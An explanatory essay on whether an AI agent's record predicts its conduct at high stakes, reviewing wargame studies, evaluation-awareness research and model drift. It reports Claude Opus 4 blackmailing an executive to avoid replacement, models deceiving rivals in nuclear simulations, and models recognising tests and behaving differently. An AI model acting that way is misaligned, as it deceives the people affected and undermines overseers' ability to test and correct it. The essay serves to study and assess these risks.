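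Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, looked at how cooperation differs when players keep the same partner and when their partners change. In the human experiment they used for comparison, people who played 100 rounds with the same partner cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time. Those whose partners changed cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, probably because they had less chance to reward or punish anyone for past behaviour.

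Most of the five models that Gao and Raffo tested cooperated at a high rate whether their partner stayed the same or changed. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, and Gemma 7B's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent when partners changed. Phi-mini-MoE's rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent, whereas people cooperate less when partners change. All five are small, older open models, and each had only one run of 100 rounds per condition. The changing-partner condition also removed the history of play and used an opponent without memory, so it changed more than the partner's identity.

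Qwen 2.5's rigid play is easy to predict, even if it is poor strategy. The model's first 20 rounds would have perfectly predicted the next 80 in either condition.

A model can respond strongly to some features of a game and barely to others. In Han and colleagues' games, the larger Qwen3 model's choices varied little with the scale of the payoffs and hardly responded to what its partner did. But it cooperated 80 per cent of the time when told it was selfish and 7 per cent when told it was cooperative.

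Grok 4.20 made the same choice in all ten rounds in about 60 per cent of its games. It was 69 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperating than after defecting, but only 19 points more likely after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had defected. This consistency was probably due in part to the language, persona and penalties staying the same throughout a game. Someone who had watched nine rounds could usually have predicted the tenth, but they would have been a poor guide to a new game with the penalties divided by 100. In games played in English, that change reduced Grok's cooperation from 88 to 14 per cent.

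## Does good conduct at low stakes predict conduct at high stakes?

So far the buyer has only seen the supplier's agent handle orders of about $100. A clean record on those orders makes it less likely that the agent would fail on the laptop order, but only if agents that would fail on large orders are also slightly careless or dishonest with small ones. If such agents handle small orders perfectly, the buyer can't use the record to tell them apart from reliable agents.

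### What a clean record adds

Suppose that a share *p* of suppliers' agents are reliable at any order value. The others would fail on a large order, but they handle each small order well with probability *q*. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.95, 800 out of 1,000 agents are reliable. After forty small orders each, all 800 have clean records, but so do about 26 of the other 200, because 0.95⁴⁰ is about 0.13. A buyer that sees a clean record is dealing with one of these 826 agents, so the probability that its agent is reliable is 800/826, or 0.97. In general, after *n* good dealings:

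probability of a reliable agent = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*ⁿ)

The table shows the result for other values of *q*, with *p* still at 0.8.

| *q* | 5 good dealings | 40 good dealings | 1,000 good dealings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 0.8 probability that an agent would be honest in a large deal, and *q* is the probability that an agent that would cheat in a large deal behaves well in a small one. If *q* is 0.95, fifty good small dealings raise the buyer's probability to about 0.98. If *q* is 1, even a thousand leave it at 0.8, because honest and dishonest agents behave the same way in small dealings. A buyer who then pays $40,000 in advance has a 20% chance of losing it, which is an expected loss of $8,000.

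A few awkward orders can be better evidence of an agent's reliability than many routine ones. For example, five orders that an unreliable agent would mishandle half the time are more informative than forty that it would mishandle 5 per cent of the time.

The buyer can't determine *q* from the forty outcomes, because reliable agents and unreliable agents with *q* at 1 produce identical records. The buyer has to estimate *p* and *q* from other evidence, such as experience with agents that have handled both small and large orders. The formula also assumes only two types of agent and that reliable ones never make mistakes, so the decimals are only illustrative.

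A shortcut called the rule of three has a similar limitation. If an agent completes *n* dealings without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because an agent with failure rate *f* has a probability of (1 − *f*)ⁿ of completing *n* dealings without a failure, and this drops to 5 per cent when *f* is about 3/*n*. Forty clean orders give an upper limit of 7.5 per cent, and it takes 300 to lower that limit to 1 per cent.

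Like TRAVOS's confidence measure, the calculation assumes a single failure rate, so the limit applies only to the kind of transaction in the record. If unreliable agents never fail on small orders, a thousand small orders without a failure correctly show that the failure rate for small orders is below 0.3 per cent, but the chance of losing the $40,000 is still 20 per cent.

### Three models in a simulated nuclear crisis

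In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave as a conflict escalates. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do (its signal) and then chose what it would actually do, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that Payne numbered from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers. A full-scale conventional assault was 80, a first tactical nuclear strike was 450, and a threat to destroy major cities was 850. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally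 gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

Each model could also see how its rival's signals and actions had compared over the previous five turns. The next table shows how often Claude's actions matched its signals.

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Less aggressive than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
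| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust at low stakes and deceiving rivals at high ones. His measure probably exaggerates the contrast. An action counted as a match if it was within 50 points of the signal. Most of the lower options are about 10 points apart, so a model could announce border raids (50), launch a full-scale assault (80) and still be counted as matching. Most of the upper options are at least 100 points apart, so a difference of one step between them counted as a mismatch.

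Payne also appears to have grouped the turns by action instead of by signal. If Claude announced a conventional assault and then used a nuclear weapon, that turn would count as a mismatch at the higher level and leave the low-level figure unchanged. A rival therefore can't learn from the 84 per cent how often Claude kept to a low-level signal.

GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. Nine games had no deadline, only a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation level was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 with one. Claude's was around 850 in both conditions. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

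Some rivals lost because they relied on GPT-5.2's record of restraint. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. On turn 19 of another game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced and forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes, and the game ended that turn. Gemini might have made a better forecast from the rules alone than from the previous 18 turns, since a player who is losing with almost no time left has little reason to hold back.

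GPT-5.2's action on turn 19 looks more like a reaction to the deadline than a trap prepared over eighteen turns, although Payne says the model "weaponized" its reputation. Its signal that turn matched its action, though Gemini couldn't see the signal until afterwards. GPT-5.2's written reasons were about losing territory as time ran out.

### How far to trust the simulation

The comparison for GPT-5.2 uses fewer than ten games in each condition. Payne also never ran the same scenario both with and without a deadline, so other differences between the scenarios might explain the change. In one deadline scenario, the models read that success required decisive nuclear action, and in another, that defeat would destroy their government. But GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game, including those where the prize was a mining concession, so the threat of destruction can't be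 the whole explanation.

Random accidents also affected the results. When a model chose an action at 125 or above, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more aggressive. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that the 46 accidents could only escalate the conflict and that Payne included them in the totals for the models' actions. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars. The model had chosen 725 in one and 950 in the other, both still far above its usual peak without a deadline. Accidents probably also explain some of the turns on which Claude did more than it had announced.

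The models were playing characters, one described in the prompt as cunning and unpredictable, and may have recognised the crisis as fiction. Their developers have since released newer models.

In all the games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Claude peaked at exactly 850 in ten of its 14 games and never chose all-out nuclear war. These limits would have been much easier for a rival to predict than the next move.

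### Stakes, deadlines and instructions

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a different result from Payne's, using a wargame about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The model players avoided war, even after League and Dawson raised the stakes by giving one side tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side also had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson can't say what explains the difference, because they ran each version only a few times and had players describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu.

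If objectives matter this much, the supplier's instructions could be a bigger risk than the price of the laptops. A system prompt that sets an end-of-month sales target would give the agent both an objective and a deadline.

Describing a situation as more dangerous had a fairly small effect in a much larger study. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 expert-written scenarios. In the 76 crisis scenarios, they added sentences saying that the country's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no statistically significant change.

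GPT-5.2 changed much less in Jensen and colleagues' test than its shift in Payne's games might suggest. Jensen and colleagues asked separate questions, with no rival, earlier turns or deadline. The two results are hard to compare directly, but GPT-5.2 may react more to a game that it is about to lose through restraint than to a sentence about danger.

A model's conduct in one kind of high-stakes decision doesn't necessarily predict its conduct in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios that Jensen and colleagues used, but it refused to cooperate with arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

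In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that wargames between models show how models behave, not how human leaders would. This limit doesn't matter to the buyer, who wants to predict a model. But Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Writing about office supplies has no such slant, so an agent that escalates in a nuclear crisis won't necessarily cheat a customer.

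### Raising the stakes gradually

The buyer can raise the stakes gradually from $100 to $40,000, as long as all goes well. Economists have studied this strategy, which they call starting small. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models a relationship in which one party sets the stakes in each period and the other cooperates or betrays. Betrayal ends the relationship. Some agents gain so little from betrayal that they would cooperate indefinitely, while others will betray sooner or later. The first party starts small so that agents of the second kind betray while the stakes are low.

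This works only if the stakes rise slowly enough, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a supplier earns 5 per cent on an honest order, and values money from the next order at 90 per cent of money now. If the current order is worth *L* and the next one *L*′, a dishonest supplier can compare two plans:

- keep the payment now, for a gain of *L*
- deliver now and keep the next payment, for a gain of 0.05*L* + 0.9*L*′

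Waiting is better for the dishonest supplier if *L*′ is more than about 1.056 times *L*. If each order is at most 5 per cent larger than the last, the supplier does best by cheating on the first order, and the buyer loses only $100. But getting from $100 to $40,000 at that rate takes more than 120 orders. Doubling the order each time takes nine steps, but it gives every dishonest supplier a reason to behave well until the last order.

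Forty equal orders followed by a huge one have the same problem if the supplier expects the huge one. At the first $100 order, a dishonest supplier would gain $100 by cheating at once, but waiting to cheat on the laptops is worth about $640, even after discounting. Every dishonest supplier would then deliver all forty small orders, so *q* would be 1. If the supplier doesn't expect a large order, cheating on the first order is slightly better than waiting, and a clean record is much better evidence. The buyer therefore has a good reason not to reveal that it plans to order laptops.

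Even a sensible schedule can fail. After a few good orders, the buyer may decide that the supplier is honest and skip ahead to the large order, and a dishonest supplier that expects this will wait to cheat until then. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, studied partners who can revise their plans in this way. His later paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, found that in the most efficient arrangements good and bad partners can be told apart quickly, unlike when partners can renegotiate. It also found that good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at the start. Hua and Watson reached a similarly optimistic conclusion even when the party that sets the stakes can change the plan.

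Experiments with people support starting with small stakes, but not very small ones. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had people play two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed total at stake. Pairs earned the most when about a third of the total was at stake in the first round. In a follow-up, *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) let players propose the split themselves. They moved towards roughly the same split, and cooperated more than when the experimenters had imposed it. If the first round is worth almost nothing, even people who plan to defect later will cooperate, because they give up almost nothing by doing so. In the split that earned the most, the second round was worth about twice as much as the first, whereas the laptop order is worth 400 times a typical earlier order.

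*Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* reports an online experiment comparing stakes that started small and grew over several periods with stakes that stayed the same. The participants who had to trust someone else earned more when the stakes grew.

This is less certain to work with language-model agents. The argument depends on the supplier or its agent comparing present gains with future ones, and being unable to return under a new name after cheating. An agent that keeps no notes between orders and has no instructions about repeat customers might not make that comparison.

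Raising the stakes gradually would still give the buyer evidence at values closer to $40,000, whatever the agent's reasons for its behaviour. But the agent might behave well at two values and worse at one between them, since some models in the payoff-scaling games cooperated less at a middle scale than at the scales on either side.

### Strategic and unstrategic failures

A change in behaviour at high stakes is strategic if the agent or its operator is responding to what it could gain or lose. It is unstrategic if it has another cause, such as unfamiliar input. On a large order, for example, a supplier's agent might misread an import form or apply a discount rule meant for small orders.

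Models also behave unstrategically in some wargames. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game, seemingly following the historical record rather than responding to the situation. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Seventy-eight per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came from these mixed prompts, so those recommendations depended heavily on chance or option order.

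The buyer can partly separate the two kinds of failure by changing one thing at a time. An order for a single laptop, with payment on delivery, involves the unfamiliar product but gives the agent almost nothing to gain by cheating. If the agent gets the specification or the tax wrong, the problem is probably competence. A $1,000 advance payment for printer paper keeps the task familiar but makes the temptation ten times larger than before. An agent that is waiting for a better chance to cheat would still pass both tests.

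If the problem isn't strategic, the buyer should make the order easier to get right by writing out the full specification, asking for several drafts and having a person check the final version. Threatening to leave a bad review won't help an agent understand an import form, although it might persuade the supplier to supervise the agent more closely.

If the risk is strategic, the buyer should reduce what the supplier could gain by cheating, because clearer wording and more small orders won't help much. It could split the purchase into forty payments of $1,000, each made only after the previous laptops arrive, so that the supplier can never take more than $1,000. Or it could use escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer has received and checked the goods. Escrow also protects the buyer's money if the agent makes an honest mistake, so it makes sense when the buyer can't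 tell which kind of failure to expect. With a 20 per cent chance of losing $40,000, that protection would be worth up to $8,000.

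## Do agents act differently when they think they are being tested?

Before paying $40,000 in advance, the buyer might run trials, such as the ten draft orders suggested earlier, or look at how the supplier's agent scored on benchmarks. Those results are a good guide only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real work. The forty paper and cable orders avoid this problem because they were real orders.

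Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is probably being tested, and any resulting change in behaviour. A model may recognise a test and still behave as usual, so recognition alone does not show that its behaviour changed. It may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

Researchers can show a model the record of an interaction and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every record, for example whether a user needed the output or an evaluator would score it. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

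Li and colleagues measure how well models distinguish tests from real interactions using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors, so the problem is probably growing.

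Some of this ability may come from recognising the format of a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best AUROC was 0.71 on ordinary records, but only 0.62 on prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose. Several models that had done well on the ordinary records did no better than chance on these prompts.

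A realistic test environment can remove most of the clues that an agent is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which another language model played the user and made up the tool results. It paired records of ordinary tasks in the imitation with records of its staff using the real Claude Code, and asked Claude models which of the two was the test. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time, and most models did worse than chance.

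The same models were much better at recognising the institute's safety tests, in which they had chances to sabotage safety research at an AI company. These tests used the same software, but the tasks were unusually sensitive, and the models often gave this as their reason for suspecting a test.

Souly and colleagues point out that an agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters less if the real task would also make it suspicious. For example, a supplier's agent might suspect a test if a customer who has only bought stationery orders $40,000 worth of laptops. If so, a trial order of that size could still be a good guide to how the agent would handle a real one, because it would be equally suspicious of both.

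### Do models mention that they suspect a test?

In the sabotage scenarios, Souly and colleagues found mentions of a possible test in 17.1 per cent of cases for the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 and 36.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the models reasoned step by step. They found none for GPT-5, but they couldn't read its reasoning.

A model's activations may differ between tests and real use even when its output doesn't mention being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, in six open-weight models. It compared activations for prompts that described the model as talking to a real user with those for matching prompts that mentioned an evaluator, and used the difference as a pattern to look for in other text. In every model, at the most informative layer, this pattern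 separated questions in an honesty benchmark from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7.

Yet the models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 replies to the benchmark questions from each model and used GPT-5.4 to check for signs of test awareness, finding none in at least 93.9 per cent of the replies. The internal pattern correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether a reply contained a remark about being tested. There were so few remarks, however, that the low correlations are weaker evidence against a link than they seem. The benchmark questions also differed from users' messages in topic, style and length, which may explain part of the internal difference.

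How often a model mentions being tested can be a misleading measure of how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, so someone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware. Donnelly and colleagues also tried several tools for detecting unspoken recognition from a model's activations, and none worked reliably.

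### Does suspecting a test change what they do?

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports one of the largest differences. Claude Opus 4 played an email agent that could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and it was told to consider first whether the situation was a test or real. In 500 runs, it called the situation real 21.4 per cent of the time and a test 64.8 per cent of the time. It committed blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs it called real and 6.5 per cent of those it called a test.

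Every run used the same prompt, so differences in the scenario can't explain the gap. But the model's verdict may not have caused its choice, since reasoning that leads to suspicion may also lead to caution for other reasons. Anthropic adds that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. Claude Opus 4 is also several generations old.

*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) tested cause and effect more directly by adjusting the weights of three open models to make them more or less likely to reason about being tested. Making Qwen3 less likely to do so doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks involving realistic websites and organisations. When the details were obviously fictitious, making models more likely to suspect a test increased harmful behaviour instead. The effect of suspicion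 therefore depended on the model and the task.

The kind of test a model suspects may explain part of this. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as a test of its limits. Similarly, a supplier's agent that thinks a trial is testing its speed might skip a check that it would make if it suspected a test of honesty.

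Other experiments found small effects. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, each in its original form and with four different framings. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons between a model's original and reframed results were statistically significant. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the original requests. Compliance fell to 12.2 per cent when they were told that the situation was real, and by a similar amount, to 13.2 per cent, when they were told that a grader would assess the response. Some individual changes were large, though. One model's compliance rose by 30 percentage points when the request was framed as hypothetical.

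Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models. This had at most a small effect on the models' answers. In the LessWrong post *The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace*, a 22-point change in a Qwen3 model's behaviour was at first attributed to such remarks, but the effect disappeared in a second sample with a preregistered plan.

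*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, found that suspicion of a test had no systematic influence on outcomes overall. However, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the runs where its reasoning showed such suspicion and in 39 per cent of the others. In one run, a model reasoned that the correct response in a test might be to refuse an instruction to pour a liquid, then poured it anyway.

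Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. This is reassuring about how the models behave in those scenarios, but less so about how they would behave in real research, because they could often recognise the scenarios as tests.

### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with ChatGPT. The researchers took users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the rates of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often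 the new model would misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates.

GPT-5.2 rarely classified these replays as tests. It classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, and the rate for replays was at most 2.6 times that. In every group of conventional tests, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of the records as tests.

Across 60 forecasts covering three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, Williams and colleagues found that the replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 84 per cent of cases. Where the replays could be compared with OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, they were right 92 per cent of the time and the existing test 54 per cent.

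The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are probably much more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, assuming the same rates as its predecessor worked about as well overall as using the replays. The replays helped mainly in categories where behaviour had changed, giving the closer forecast in 8 of 11.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Accurate forecasts therefore needed replay software that behaved like the live service, as well as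 realistic messages.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their tools depend on things outside the conversation, such as the current stock level. Williams and colleagues replayed OpenAI's coding agent by using a language model to imitate its tools. They gave this model a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool results, among other aids. They then showed another model a real run and an imitated one and asked it which was real. It chose the imitation 49.5 per cent of the time, very close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

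The buyer can't replay orders itself because it has no access to the supplier's model. It could ask the supplier to replay other customers' past laptop orders through the current agent, without charging anyone, to estimate how often such orders go wrong.

### How much should a trial count?

Some evaluators already give less weight to tests that a model recognises. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, the AI testing company Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

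The formula from the previous section shows how quickly trials can become less informative when agents recognise them. Suppose again that 80 per cent of suppliers' agents are reliable. The others would mishandle an awkward order half the time, but always behave well when they recognise a trial. If they recognise each trial with probability *t*, they pass it with probability *t* + 0.5(1 − *t*). Suppose the buyer's chosen agent passes all ten trials with awkward orders.

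| Chance of recognising each trial | Chance that an unreliable agent passes all ten | Probability that an agent that passes is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 5.6% | 0.99 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.87 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 |

The more easily an agent can recognise a trial, the less a pass should count. If the agent recognises 90 per cent of trials, the buyer needs about fourteen passes to get as much evidence as one pass would give in a trial that the agent takes for a real order.

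This is a pessimistic case, since many models behave much the same whether or not they suspect a test. The discount should also be smaller for competence than for honesty. Recognising a test won't help an agent fill in an import form if it doesn't know how, but it might lead the agent to admit a shortage it would hide from a real customer.

If suspecting a test usually makes the agent more careful, a failed trial deserves more weight than a pass, because the agent failed despite taking extra care. If the agent is careless when it thinks nothing real is at stake, a failure may make it look worse than it is. The buyer can avoid much of this uncertainty by using an order it needs as the trial. The single laptop suggested earlier, ordered from the usual account for an employee who needs it, is better evidence than ten orders marked "test".

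## Does a record still apply after the model, prompt or tools change?

The trial laptop, like the forty orders before it, shows how the supplier's agent behaved at the time. A week later, the agent may have a new model, a new prompt or new tools, and the buyer's record may no longer describe how it behaves. People usually make such changes for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or fixing a fault, not to deceive the buyer.

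### A new model under an old name

The supplier often doesn't control the model. The supplier's harness sends text to another company's API and requests a model by name. Some names refer to one fixed version, while others, often ending in "latest", refer to whichever version the provider currently offers.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the task. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions. The versions had different dates in their names, so a careful user could tell them apart.

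*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger change under a single model name, "gpt-5-chat-latest". The tests used a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, the model's replies showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. By October, the balance had reversed. A different team ran the August conversations, which might explain part of the change, but probably not all of it, because GPT-4o's results stayed about the same between the two sets of tests.

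Even a name that should refer to one fixed model doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. Over about four months they found 37 suspected changes, none of them at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

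The 37 changes work out at 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random, an agent that relies on one endpoint has about a 35 per cent chance of at least one change in six months. Many of the changes may be harmless, because the method is sensitive enough to detect a single step of extra training. One of them probably affected only how the software split text into tokens.

Some changes are much bigger. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. In one case, the hosting company redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. It announced this in its public changelog, so a supplier could have found out, but the supplier's customers probably wouldn't have known to look.

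Providers can also miss the effects of their own updates. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the results of its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A supplier's agent with the same fault might fill orders for paper as before, but promise an impossible delivery date for laptops because the buyer seemed to want it.

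The systems that run a model can develop faults even when the model stays the same. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved in September. Two buyers dealing with the same agent during those weeks could have recorded quite different behaviour.

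### Does the operator get the model it pays for?

If an operator buys access to a model through a reseller, the reseller can also change the model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a service's answers to chosen questions with known models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

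These resellers operate outside official channels, so their failure rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary hosting companies. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed fingerprint test doesn't prove which model produced the answers, or that the reseller meant to deceive. But an honest supplier could be wrong about which model its agent runs on.

The supplier could check whether the service behind its agent has substituted a different model. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that compares a suspect service with the official one, using questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. The test detected all 155 substitutions tried across 16 endpoints and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. The buyer can't run it because the buyer has access only to the supplier's agent, not to the service behind it.

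### Edits to the prompt and settings

An operator can change an agent's behaviour in minutes by editing its system prompt, and customers normally never see the edit. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026:

- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times.
- A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive.
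- A new line in the system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. One evaluation later showed a 3 per cent drop in performance for two models.

Anthropic had tested the prompt for several weeks before release and found no loss of quality. Users complained during this period, but the three changes affected different users at different times, and the company at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. A buyer with one supplier and a few orders a week would find it even harder to distinguish a real change from normal variation.

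Changing a setting can also expose a problem the model already had. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gave a small Qwen model extra training on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. Kaplan produced this effect deliberately in one small model, so it may be rare in practice. But if the supplier's agent had the same problem, all forty orders could go well and the problem could appear only when the operator turned reasoning off to save money.

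### Changes to tools

*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) gave models pairs of identical tools and added a sentence to one tool's description, saying that it was the most effective and that the model should use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. If the supplier's agent chooses between two couriers, one courier could win most of the deliveries by rewriting the description of its booking tool, even if the supplier changes nothing.

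The buyer might notice a different courier's name on the parcel, but most tool changes give no such visible sign. The effect may be smaller in practice because real couriers differ in price and speed, whereas the models in this experiment had only the description to guide them.

When an agent is given a new tool, its earlier record doesn't include any use of that tool. An agent without access to refunds can't issue a wrong one, so forty orders without a refund mistake are no evidence of how it will handle refunds once it can issue them.

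### One model in different harnesses

A new harness may change how well an agent works even if the agent's messages look just like the old ones. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3 per cent of first attempts in the Claude Code harness and 69.8 per cent in Codex, OpenAI's harness. GLM-5.1's results differed by less than one percentage point between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a set of coding problems of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent in one harness and 34 per cent in another.

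Replacing the model can also change an agent's success rate. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects coding results in which moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 in the same harness raised the rate from 49.0 to 73.2 per cent. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent depending on the harness.

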